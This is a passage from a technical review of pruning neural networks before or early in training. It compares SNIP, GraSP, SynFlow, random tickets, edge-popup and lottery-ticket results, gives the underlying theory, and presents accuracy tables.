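At high sparsity, SNIP can also leave a layer with almost no weights, which blocks the signal. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) used SNIP to remove 98% of the weights of VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 81.4%, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 72.6% for the full network to 10.8%.

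### GraSP

GraSP tries to preserve the network's ability to learn. The squared length of the gradient is the rate at which the loss falls at the first small training step, and GraSP estimates how deleting each weight would change it. If H is the Hessian of the loss, the estimated change from deleting w is −2w(Hg), where (Hg) is that weight's entry in the product of H and the gradient. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking, so

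GraSP score = −w · (Hg)

GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores, whose deletion should increase the gradient norm most or reduce it least. Like SNIP, it needs a batch of labelled data and prunes in one step. Software can compute the Hessian-gradient product, Hg, without building the full Hessian.

In the two-weight network, the first example gives Hg = (−11, −33) and scores of 5.5 and −6.6, so GraSP removes w₁. This increases the squared length of the gradient from 12.1 to 25.6, but only because the error grows from 1.1 to 1.6, so a larger gradient can simply mean that the network starts training from a worse point.

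In the second example, w₁ scores −4.5 and w₂ scores 0.6, so GraSP removes w₂ and keeps w₁. By this estimate, deleting w₁ would reduce the squared length by 9, which is impossible because it starts at only 0.9. Deleting w₁ would actually raise it to 14.4.

Frankle and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real networks. They inverted each method, removing the weights it ranked as most important and keeping those it ranked as least important. Accuracy fell for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude, as expected. For GraSP, accuracy stayed the same on the convolutional networks but fell on a small fully connected network for MNIST. Removing the weights whose GraSP scores were closest to zero worked better than the original rule, which suggests that the size of a weight's effect on the gradient is more useful than its direction.

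### SynFlow

SynFlow uses no data at all. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds the network an input made entirely of ones and adds up the outputs to get a total, R. Each weight's score is

SynFlow score = |∂R/∂w · w|

In a plain layered network, R is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of each path's weights. A weight's score is the part of R that comes from paths through that weight.

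Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, and the second has 0.9 and 0.1. Pruning half the weights by magnitude would keep 0.9 and 0.5, both in the first layer, and leave nothing connected to the output. In this network, SynFlow scores each weight by the product of the two weights on its path. Both of the first neuron's weights score 0.20 and both of the second's score 0.09, so SynFlow keeps the complete path through the first neuron.

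The scores in each layer add up to R. If a layer has only one weight left, that weight scores R, and no other weight can score higher. The network therefore stays connected for as long as possible if the scores are recalculated after every deletion. To save time, SynFlow removes weights in 100 rounds and recalculates the scores once per round. When the goal is to keep 1% of the weights, each round removes about 4.5% of those that remain.

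This protects only the layers that the signal has to pass through. Residual networks also have shortcut connections that skip layers, and SynFlow can empty these without disconnecting the network. In ResNet-50, it removed all the weights from three of the four shortcut layers that contain weights.

Pruning can also remove whole neurons. Once a neuron loses some of its outgoing weights, fewer paths run through its incoming weights, so their scores fall and they are more likely to be pruned in the next round. In Frankle and colleagues' tests, SynFlow removed 29% to 69% of the neurons, depending on the network, while SNIP removed 5% to 32% and GraSP 1% to 14% at the same sparsities.

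### Accuracy compared with random pruning and pruning after training

Frankle and colleagues compared the three scores, and magnitude at initialization, with two benchmarks. One removed random weights before training. The other trained the network, removed the smallest weights in one step and trained it again. They ran every experiment with three or five seeds and trained each pruned network for a full schedule. The table shows the highest sparsity at which each approach still matched the full network's accuracy.

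| Network and dataset | Random, before training | Best score, before training | Magnitude, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% (SNIP and SynFlow) | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 20% | 89.3% (SNIP) | 96.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | low | no better than random | 73.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | low | no better than random | 67.2% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. To match the accuracy of the full VGG-16, pruning with the best early scores had to keep 41% of the weights, about six times as many as pruning after training required. For ResNet-18, the ratio was about three. Even when pruning with early scores didn't reach full accuracy, it generally did better than random pruning.

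They also replicated experiments from the original papers. These are their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five seeds:

| Network | Full network | Score | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 93.5% | SNIP | 93.5% | 93.4% | three of five runs diverged |
| VGG-19 | 93.5% | GraSP | 92.8% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| 32-layer wide ResNet | 94.5% | SNIP | 92.5% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
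| 32-layer wide ResNet | 94.5% | GraSP | 92.2% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

On ImageNet, which was harder, the full ResNet-50 reached 76.2% accuracy. SNIP reached 73.9% with 60% of the weights removed, 71.2% with 80% and 65.7% with 90%. GraSP reached 73.4%, 71.0% and 67.0% at the same levels.

Some of SNIP's early reputation came from weak baselines. The original paper reported that a VGG-16 with 97% of its weights removed reached 92.0% accuracy, slightly above the full network's 91.7%. Frankle and colleagues got almost the same accuracy after pruning, 92.1%, but their full network was better trained and reached 93.6%, so pruning lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

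No score was best in every test. Plain magnitude did best on ResNet-20 at moderate sparsities, even though the starting weights are random. It could do so because programmers usually draw smaller starting weights for layers whose neurons have more inputs. Under a common rule, the standard deviation for n inputs is √(2/n), which is 0.27 for 27 inputs and 0.021 for 4,608. A single cutoff of 0.03 would then keep about 91% of the weights in the layer with 27 inputs and 15% in the layer with 4,608. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread of starting weights, magnitude did no better than random pruning. Its advantage had come from how much of each layer it pruned, since the weights it kept within a layer were arbitrary.

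### Layer shares or particular weights

The other scores might also work because of the share of weights they keep in each layer. Shuffling the mask tests this by keeping the same number of weights in each layer but choosing their positions at random. Suppose a method keeps 300 of the 1,000 weights in one layer and 200 of the 9,000 in another. After shuffling, about 90 of the original choices remain in the first layer and 4 in the second, so the new mask shares only about 19% of its weights with the old one. If the network trains just as well, the method's choice of positions was no better than a random draw, and only the number of weights it kept in each layer helped.

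Frankle and colleagues found that all four methods kept their accuracy after shuffling. SynFlow's accuracy even improved on two of the residual networks at extreme sparsities, probably because shuffling spread the surviving weights over more neurons. Giving the kept weights new random starting values made no difference either. Both changes hurt masks from trained networks. On ResNet-20, magnitude pruning after training matched the full network up to 73.8% sparsity, but only up to 49% with a shuffled mask or new starting values.

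The shuffle test shows that a method's chosen weights are no better than a random choice that keeps the same share of each layer, but the method may have missed a better set. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP to trained networks, its masks were more accurate than those it produced before training. Shuffling these masks clearly hurt ResNet-18, though it made little difference on the two CIFAR-10 networks. So at least part of the problem is when the weights are scored.

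The share of weights kept in each layer doesn't need to be exact. In the early layers of ResNet-20, SynFlow kept more than 70% of the weights and GraSP kept less than 40%, yet the best and worst early pruning methods ended within one percentage point of each other in accuracy.

Su and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion, and also tested whether the scores need real data. They computed SNIP and GraSP masks from images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was as good as with masks chosen on real data. If changing the data reversed any rankings in these large networks, as it did in the two-weight example, the reversals did not affect accuracy.

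They then dispensed with scores. In their "random tickets", a fixed formula sets the share of weights to keep in each layer, and the choice within each layer is random. For residual networks with L layers, the share kept in layer l is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except that the final layer always keeps 30%. In a ten-layer network, the formula gives 110 for the first layer, 42 for the fifth and 2 for the tenth, so early layers stay much denser. For VGG networks, they divided the formula by l² to make the share fall faster. These are the results for a 32-layer residual network of double the usual width:

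| Dataset and sparsity | Full network | SNIP | GraSP | Random tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 94.6% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 98% | 94.6% | 87.9% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 90% | 62.9% | 54.5% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 98% | 62.9% | 32.1% | 39.4% | 43.9% |

Random tickets also reached 92.5% accuracy with VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 at 98% sparsity, where SNIP was unreliable. Su and colleagues designed the formula after looking at the layer shares that SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets produced, but it contains no information about individual weights. The usual baseline was random pruning spread evenly over the layers, and comparing the scores with it therefore gives them credit for layer shares that a simple formula can supply.

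In the same study, one-shot lottery tickets, whose masks come from trained networks, also kept their accuracy when Su and colleagues corrupted the data or shuffled the mask. The ResNet ticket reached 92.6% on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, about the same as a random ticket. When they kept the trained weight values and restarted only the learning-rate schedule, accuracy rose to 94.1%, but it fell to 93.0% when they chose the mask using half the data. Some of the advantage of pruning after training therefore comes from the trained weight values, which methods that prune before training cannot use.

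### Why the scores miss

SNIP and GraSP score each weight as if all the others stayed in place, but then remove most of the weights together. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* measured how much this matters for an untrained VGG-16. SNIP is supposed to keep the loss close to that of the full network, and GraSP is supposed to keep the gradient large. At high sparsity, masks from iterative pruning usually did better on both measures, even though iterative pruning is not designed to do either. Masks chosen by magnitude sometimes did better too.

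Better optimization would not fix GraSP. In the same paper, a direct search for masks that maximize the size of the gradient found masks with large gradients, but they trained poorly, and preserving the loss was a much better goal.

SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning use very different signals but end up with similar accuracy. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) offer a different explanation for their failures. They argue that all four methods fall short because their masks contain so little information about the data.

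### The case for pruning before training

Early pruning works in some settings. SNIP removed 89% of ResNet-18's weights on TinyImageNet with no loss of accuracy, and 95% of VGG-19's on CIFAR-10 with a loss of 0.1 points. Someone who wants a smaller network doesn't need to know whether the particular weights kept were special. It is useful just to know what fraction of the weights to keep in each layer. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow still found good fractions when the starting weights had the same spread in every layer, but pruning by magnitude could not.

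Scoring weights before training also takes little compute, since SNIP needs only one gradient calculation. Iterative pruning with rewinding took 3,058 epochs to remove 98.6% of a ResNet-20's weights, while the SNIP version needed only the usual 160 epochs of training. The sparse network should in principle also need less computation from the first step of training, but the actual reduction depends on the hardware. Tscheschner and colleagues note that ordinary graphics processors can't take full advantage of zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix.

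Tscheschner and colleagues included all three scores in their 2026 experiments, which makes for one of the fairest recent comparisons because every method used the same training setup. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a limited number of labels and 95% of its weights removed:

| Method | When it chooses the mask | Accuracy, few labels | Accuracy, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | no pruning | 17.5% | 52.5% |
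| Random | before training | 13.0% | 41.8% |
| GraSP | before training | 13.0% | 48.4% |
| SNIP | before training | 16.8% | 49.9% |
| SynFlow | before training | 16.3% | 50.5% |
| RigL | during training | 14.5% | 54.3% |
| Magnitude, one step | after training | 17.5% | 52.2% |

With more labels, SNIP and SynFlow recovered about four-fifths of the gap between random pruning and pruning after training. The comparison didn't include shuffled masks or random masks that keep the same share of weights in each layer, so the recovery may come entirely from how many weights each layer keeps. The network also started from weights pretrained on unlabelled images, so the test is closer to pruning a pretrained model before fine-tuning than to pruning a random network. RigL did best with more labels and poorly with few. It keeps the number of weights fixed but repeatedly replaces small weights with removed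 ones whose gradients are large.

*Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, another 2026 comparison, favours pruning during training by a wider margin but is harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, its gradual pruning method reached 93.4% accuracy with a VGG-19 at 98% sparsity, compared with 92.2% for GraSP. With a smaller VGG network at 97% sparsity, it reached 93.1%, compared with about 92.0% for SNIP. On MNIST at 98% sparsity, it reached 98.35%, compared with 97.6% for SNIP.

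The SNIP and GraSP figures come from the original papers, while the new networks were trained with newer techniques and for up to 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, where 160 is typical. Each result also comes from a single run, so a gap of about one point could be due to the training as much as to the mask. In a more informative control within the study, gradually removing weights from a ResNet-18 to reach 72.9% sparsity gave 95.1% accuracy when the weights were chosen by magnitude and 92.4% when they were chosen at random. Some of this difference may still come from how many weights each layer kept, since magnitude pruning can thin some layers more than others.

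### Learning the mask before the weights

Newer methods try to account for how weights depend on one another. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi introduced PX (short for "path exclusion") in 2024. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table that records how a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. PX looks for a sparse network whose kernel resembles the full network's, so the two should learn similarly. The kernel describes training exactly only if the network behaves almost linearly in its weights. According to the Concrete Ticket Search paper, PX improves somewhat on the earlier scores but doesn't rival iterative pruning with rewinding.

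*Rare Gems* (2022) dispenses with a formula for the score. Its method, Gem-Miner, freezes the starting weights and uses gradient descent to learn which of them to keep, so that the masked network already performs the task before its weights have moved. Ordinary training follows. Concrete Ticket Search also learns the mask with the weights frozen, but its main version first trains the network for a few epochs. These are the results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 98.6% of the weights removed, and the epochs include training the pruned network:

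| Method | Starting point for the mask | Total epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraSP | initialization | 160 | 62.6% |
| SNIP | initialization | 160 | 67.7% |
| SynFlow | initialization | 161 | 70.2% |
| Gem-Miner | initialization | 320 | 77.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, short search | after 7.5 epochs | 180 | 79.0% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, full search | after 7.5 epochs | 320 | 80.3% |
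| Iterative pruning with rewinding | repeated full training | 3,058 | 80.9% |

Gem-Miner's figure comes from its own paper, which tuned the training settings extensively, so the comparison is not strictly equal. All the methods fall far short of the 92.3% that Ma and colleagues obtained from a full residual network, so none found a winning ticket at this sparsity. But Gem-Miner closes most of the gap between the simple scores and iterative pruning, with about a tenth of the computation that iterative pruning needs.

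Gem-Miner's masks also pass the shuffle test, unlike those of the simple scores, and so do the masks from a version of Concrete Ticket Search that works directly on the random starting weights. With Concrete Ticket Search, shuffling the mask within layers or reinitializing the weights consistently lowered accuracy, especially at high sparsity. Particular weights can therefore matter even at initialization. Finding them took a long search using the training data, in which gradient descent adjusted the mask while the weights stayed fixed.

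## Why a good mask may have to be learned from data

*No Free Prune* (Kumar and colleagues) argues that SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow fail to find winning tickets because their masks depend too little on the training data. A mask is a long list of yes-or-no choices, and it adds to what the network can store in the values of its remaining weights only if those choices are fitted to the data, as they are when the mask comes from training.

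### How much information a mask can hold

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose the starting weights are fixed and a pruning method always produces one of four masks, each equally likely when a new dataset is drawn from the same source. Someone who hasn't seen the dataset needs two bits, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions, to identify the mask. If the dataset determines the mask, the mutual information between them is two bits. If the method ignores the dataset and picks a mask at random, the mutual information is zero, because seeing the dataset doesn't help to predict the mask.

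SynFlow uses no data, so its masks have no mutual information with the dataset. Masks from SNIP and GraSP could have some, but Kumar and colleagues expect very little. Su and colleagues found that scrambled images gave equally good masks, which suggests that any information these masks take from the data is of little use.

The upper limit for any method depends on the number of possible masks. If a mask keeps a share q of p weights, the limit is about

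p · [q · log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) · log₂(1/(1 − q))] bits

The formula printed in *No Free Prune* is missing the factor p on its second term. For a million weights and q = 5%, the two terms are about 216,000 and 70,000 bits, for a total of 286,000.

| Share of 1,000,000 weights kept | Weights kept | Most bits the mask can carry | Bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
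| 20% | 200,000 | 722,000 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 286,000 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 81,000 | 8.1 |

Kumar and colleagues define the effective parameter count as the number of weights kept plus the mutual information between the mask and the data. At 95% sparsity, a network with a data-free mask has 50,000 effective parameters, while one with a learned mask could have up to 336,000. It would reach this theoretical maximum only if every possible set of 50,000 weights were equally likely to be kept when the dataset is redrawn. The actual count is lower because weights that start out large are more likely to be kept.

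### The Law of Robustness

The effective parameter count comes from a theorem called the Law of Robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke published in 2023. It concerns networks that fit their training labels more closely than the noise in those labels should allow, which means that they have memorized some of the noise. For n training examples with d dimensions each and a network with p parameters, the theorem gives a minimum steepness, where steepness is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the minimum is

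steepness ≥ ε · √(nd/p)

where ε is how far below the noise level the training error falls. A network with few parameters can still memorize noise, but its output has to swing sharply between nearby inputs. Bubeck and Sellke took this as a reason why networks need so many parameters, since smooth functions presumably cope better with new or slightly altered inputs.

Kumar and colleagues proved a version in which the effective parameter count replaces p. Because label noise is random, a smooth function fixed in advance hardly correlates with it, at least on high-dimensional data of a suitable kind. A function chosen after seeing the data can correlate with the noise, but the mutual information between the function and the data limits how much. Part of that information is in the mask and the rest in the values of the kept weights. If both parts are small, the network can fit the noise only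 by being steep.

Removing 95% of the weights without looking at the data divides the parameter count p by 20, which raises the minimum steepness by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. With 336,000 effective parameters, the factor would be only 1.7.

However, the simple sum overstates the mask's value, because in the full theorem each kept weight counts for several bits instead of one. The number of bits per weight is log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε), where W is the size of the range the weights can occupy and J is how strongly the output responds to them. If WJ/ε were 100, each weight would count for 12.6 bits. The 50,000 weights would then supply about 628,000 bits and the mask at most 286,000 more, and the best possible mask would lower the factor from 4.5 to 3.7. Larger values of WJ/ε would make the mask count for even less.

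### Experiments on mask information

Estimating the mutual information directly is feasible only in tiny networks. Kumar and colleagues did so in networks with 21 parameters, each trained on six data points with random labels. They drew 32,000 samples and counted how often each mask appeared. Masks from iterative pruning and from magnitude pruning after training carried more information than those from SNIP and GraSP. At high sparsity, though, every method removed a whole layer of these networks, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that the experiment is representative.

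For larger networks they used two indirect measures. One was how much noisy training data a pruned network could memorize, which they tested on 30 random points with random labels, on images of clothing with added noise (FashionMNIST) and on a noisy version of CIFAR-10. Networks pruned iteratively memorized more than networks pruned at initialization with the same number of weights. The results were averaged over 250 small networks in the first test and ten seeds in the second. The theory predicts this difference, but a mask might also help simply by keeping a better share of each layer. Shuffling the masks within layers would have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

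The other measure was the correlation between a network's outputs and the noise in its training labels. The labels were the outputs of a second, random network plus noise. The dataset had 1,000 examples of 50 dimensions, and the results were averaged over 25 repetitions. The correlation rose during each round of training and dropped each time weights were removed, until about a tenth of the weights were left. It vanished when the experimenters added enough noise to the gradients. So training puts information about the dataset into the network. But this measure covers the weights and the mask together, so it can't show how much of that information is in the mask.

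### Gaps in the argument

The theorem limits a network's smoothness but not its accuracy, so a network with an uninformative mask could fit its training set and still classify new images well if it was steep. The theorem also gives only a minimum for mutual information, and a mask that stored a copy of the training data would have high mutual information but be useless for pruning. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the condition about fitting noise doesn't apply to large language models that see each piece of text only once.

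Mutual information counts only what distinguishes one dataset from another drawn from the same source. In every sample of handwritten digits, the images have blank edges. A mask that removes the connections from the edge pixels will be nearly the same for each sample, so it has almost no mutual information with the sample, even though someone had to look at digits to choose it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good mask based on general facts about images. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026), a theoretical study of very wide networks, finds that data-dependent scores pick up such facts. In the limit, some methods thin the network evenly, while a slightly simplified SNIP concentrates the connections on the active input features.

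The theorem also does not establish how much training a good mask requires. One could in principle test every possible mask on the data without training a single weight, and Kumar and colleagues point out that the winning mask would have high mutual information with the data because the data had selected it. Under its assumptions, their argument rules out a smooth, very sparse network whose mask ignores the dataset, but it leaves open whether a good mask can be found before the weights are trained.

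Concrete Ticket Search learns its mask with the weights frozen. At 99.3% sparsity, it took 7.9 minutes to produce a ResNet-20 that reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while iterative pruning with rewinding took 95.2 minutes to reach 68.3%. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* attributes the failure of simple scores such as SNIP to their neglect of interactions between weights, not to a lack of information. Its results don't show which explanation is right, because the method both uses far more data than SNIP and chooses the weights jointly.

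### Accurate subnetworks in random networks

Some results seem to contradict the idea that a mask needs the data, because they find good networks inside random ones. Zhou and colleagues had already learned masks that made small untrained networks accurate. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues did the same on ImageNet with a method called edge-popup. It gives every weight w a score s, uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and never changes the weights themselves. After each batch it updates every score, including those of weights not in use:

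s ← s − α · g · w

where α is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss for that weight. The product g · w is the quantity that SNIP computes once at the start. Edge-popup keeps its sign, so that a weight gains when its contribution would lower the loss, and adds it up over 100 epochs, recalculating the gradient as the mask changes.

| Network | Weights in use | Weights trained? | ImageNet accuracy |
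|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 30% kept | 7.6 million | no | 68.6% |
| ResNet-50, full | 25 million | yes | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, 30% kept | 20.6 million | no | 73.3% |
| ResNet-34, full | 21.8 million | yes | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, full | 69 million | yes | 78.1% |

The subnetwork of untrained weights in the Wide ResNet-50 was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size, but less accurate than the trained Wide ResNet-50. The starting weights in each layer all had the same magnitude and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, accuracy fell to 68.0%. When Ramanujan and colleagues also trained the selected weights, the ImageNet subnetworks were still less accurate than the full trained networks.

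These results are consistent with Kumar and colleagues' argument. The random weights contain no information about ImageNet, so everything the network learned must be in the mask. A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can hold up to about 61 million bits, and edge-popup found this one over 100 passes through the training data.

*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, July 2026) compared masks from different sources. It pruned a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, using 5,000 FashionMNIST images and three seeds, and returned the weights to their starting values before testing. FashionMNIST has ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

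| Source of the mask (90% of weights removed) | Accuracy with untrained weights |
|---|---|
| Random | 8.9% |
| SNIP | 9.5% |
| GraSP | 11.3% |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | 64.2% |
| Edge-popup | 77.7% |
| Double-scoring | 78.0% |

Double-scoring is a variant of edge-popup in which the real weights compete with dummy entries, so the share of weights kept in each layer adjusts automatically. At equal sparsity, it was hardly more accurate than edge-popup. Its advantage is reliability, since edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on the share chosen for each layer.

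Training the weights almost erased these differences. The SNIP and GraSP masks then reached more than 83%, and the double-scoring mask, which kept more weights, reached 83.4%. The pruned networks still had about 33,000 weights for 5,000 images, so the weights could learn what the mask had left out. At least at this sparsity, a learned mask was essential only when the weights were frozen. At 98.6% sparsity, even edge-popup does no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, where the Concrete Ticket Search paper quotes an accuracy of 10.0% for it.

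### How wide the random network must be

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that any sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that is accurate without training. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved this conjecture, known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. It showed that, for any target network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep and wide enough can be pruned to give nearly the same outputs. The proof approximates each target weight with a random weight close to it. Finding one within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 random draws, and these draws add up across all the target weights.

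Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the width enormously by using sums. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers are 0.82, −0.61, 0.15 and −0.44. The closest single number, 0.15, is off by 0.22, but 0.82 − 0.44 = 0.38 is off by only 0.01. Since n numbers have 2ⁿ subsets, the numbers needed grow only with the logarithm of the precision. For a target network of width d and depth l, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ, the random network needs a width of about

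d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

times a constant. For d = 500, l = 2 and ε = δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 11.5. Malach and colleagues' bound, as Pensia and colleagues restate it, would multiply the width by d⁴l²/ε², or 2.5 quadrillion, again leaving out constants. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, a 2025 paper, takes the hypothesis to the attention layers used in transformers.

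The proofs don't show how to find a good mask without data. Pensia and colleagues showed that the same random network contains, with high probability, an approximation of every target network of a given size. The random weights don't favour any task, so the mask alone determines which of these networks one gets. In their experiment, they first trained a network on MNIST to 97.19% accuracy, then used a solver to rebuild each of its 397,000 weights as a sum of random numbers. Accuracy stayed the same, but the mask came from trained weights, and the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

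The lower bound on the random network's size comes from counting bits. A network with p weights has 2ᵖ masks, so a mask can specify at most p bits. Describing a layer of d² target weights to a precision of ε takes about d² · log(1/ε) bits, so the random network must have at least about that many weights. As in *No Free Prune*, choosing which weights to keep serves the same function as adjusting parameters.

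Sparse subnetworks require still wider random networks. As Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pointed out, the subnetworks in the logarithmic proof keep a constant fraction of all the weights and are barely sparse. If only k of n random numbers may be used to approximate one target weight, they showed that it is enough, for a fixed chance of success, to have

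n · H(k/n) ≥ c · log₂(k/ε)

where c is a constant and H(q) is the expression in square brackets in the formula for mask information. The left side is therefore the most information that the choice of k numbers can carry. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, nine random numbers are enough if four may be kept, but 38 are needed if only one may be.

None of these proofs gives a fast way to find the mask. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible data distribution. This worst-case result also holds for ordinary training. Natale and colleagues note that, in practice, learning a mask by gradient descent generally takes at least as much computation as training the weights. Removing whole neurons is less powerful than removing single weights. Malach and colleagues found that, in networks with one hidden layer, removing neurons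 is equivalent to training only the output weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) reports an exponential gap between the two kinds of pruning.

### Many adequate sets

In the example with four numbers, 0.82 − 0.61 + 0.15 = 0.36 is as close to the target as the other solution, 0.38, and the two have only one number in common. Ramanujan and colleagues' argument for the existence of good subnetworks implies that such alternatives are likely in general. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being good, the expected number of good ones is q · S, which becomes very large as the network gets wider because S grows so fast with width.

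Pensia and colleagues allowed about 21 random numbers for each target weight, which gives about 2.1 million subsets. If the numbers are uniform between −1 and 1, roughly 9,000 of these subsets can be expected to sum to within 0.01 of a small target weight. Two of those 9,000 picked at random would share about half of their members, as would any two random subsets. The alternatives multiply across the weights of a network, so two masks on the same random weights could compute nearly the same function and overlap no more than random masks do.

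The number of alternatives drops quickly when the mask has to be sparse. If the mask must keep exactly two of the 21 numbers, only about two of the 210 possible pairs come close enough, and if it may keep only one, there is usually no solution. The number of adequate sets of weights in a random network therefore depends on how much wider the network is than the task requires and on how few weights the mask may keep.

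## How early in training the important weights can be found

Iterative magnitude pruning trains the full network to completion before choosing a mask. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow choose a mask without any training, and it is usually worse. A short period of training might be enough for some small subset of the weights to be trainable to full accuracy from their current values, even if nobody can yet tell which subset. It might also be enough to identify which weights to keep. The evidence for the first possibility is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

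### The branching test

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues devised a test for when the outcome of training stops being open:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Train both copies to the end, giving each a different data order and different random alterations of the images.
3. Measure the error barrier on the straight line between the two trained copies.

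A network is called stable at step k if two copies trained separately from that step end up linearly connected. The copies share their starting weights and first k steps, so only the later randomness differs. Each figure is the average of nine comparisons over three random starts.

When the copies separated at step 0, only the small MNIST network was stable. In the larger networks, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. All of them became stable later, well before training ended:

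| Network and dataset | Full network stable from | Weights left after pruning | Pruned network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | 3.5% | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | 16.8% | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | 1.5% | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | 30% | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | 30% | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

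Copies made later in training have fewer steps left in which to diverge, which could explain this pattern by itself. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run from step k, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the earlier experiment. The ImageNet figures are less certain because they are based on test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step they tried.

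The pruned networks in the table come from magnitude pruning, but with the surviving weights returned to their values at step k instead of step 0. At these sparsities, resetting to step 0 does not recover full accuracy in the four larger networks under standard training. The pruned ResNet-20 reached 88.5% accuracy after this reset, compared with 91.7% for the full network and 88.6% for a random mask. Rewinding to about step 500 let it match the full network. All four pruned networks first reached full accuracy at almost the same rewinding step at which their copies became linearly connected. Lowering the learning rate or adding warmup made resetting to step 0 work, and also made the pruned networks stable from step 0.

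Stability and full accuracy coincide only over a limited range of sparsities. For ResNet-20, they coincided with between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights left, and for VGG-16 with between 6.9% and 1.5%. With more than 80% of ResNet-20's weights left, even a random mask reached full accuracy. With fewer than 13.4% left, no rewinding step gave full accuracy, although the error still fell once the network became stable. So stability seems necessary for a very sparse network to reach full accuracy, but it isn't sufficient.

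In an earlier version of this work, *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured the distance between the copies' weights instead of the barrier. Two copies of a pruned LeNet ended 20.7 apart, compared with 58.6 for random masks. For the 20-layer residual network at its standard learning rate, the distances were 66.4 and 66.7, so the chosen mask was no more stable than a random one. Rewinding to a point within the first 500 steps made the chosen mask more stable than a random one, and for VGG-19 a point within the first 100 steps was enough. Rewinding to a point too late in training often lowered accuracy again, probably because too few steps remained to recover from the pruning.

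In these results, the weight values came from step 500 but the mask came from training to the end, often repeatedly, so none of them shows that the network could have been pruned at step 500. Two stable copies would also not necessarily keep the same weights when pruned, since linearly connected networks can have entirely different masks.

### Changing a single weight

The step at which a network becomes stable also depends on the size of the disturbance. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order and changed the weights of one copy once. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier between the trained copies. Small changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the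 starting weights, had any effect.

ResNet-20 therefore becomes more tolerant of disturbances gradually. By roughly step 2,000 it can absorb the disturbance caused by a new data order, and its tolerance keeps increasing after that. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably compute different functions, though they can't rule out a better matching.

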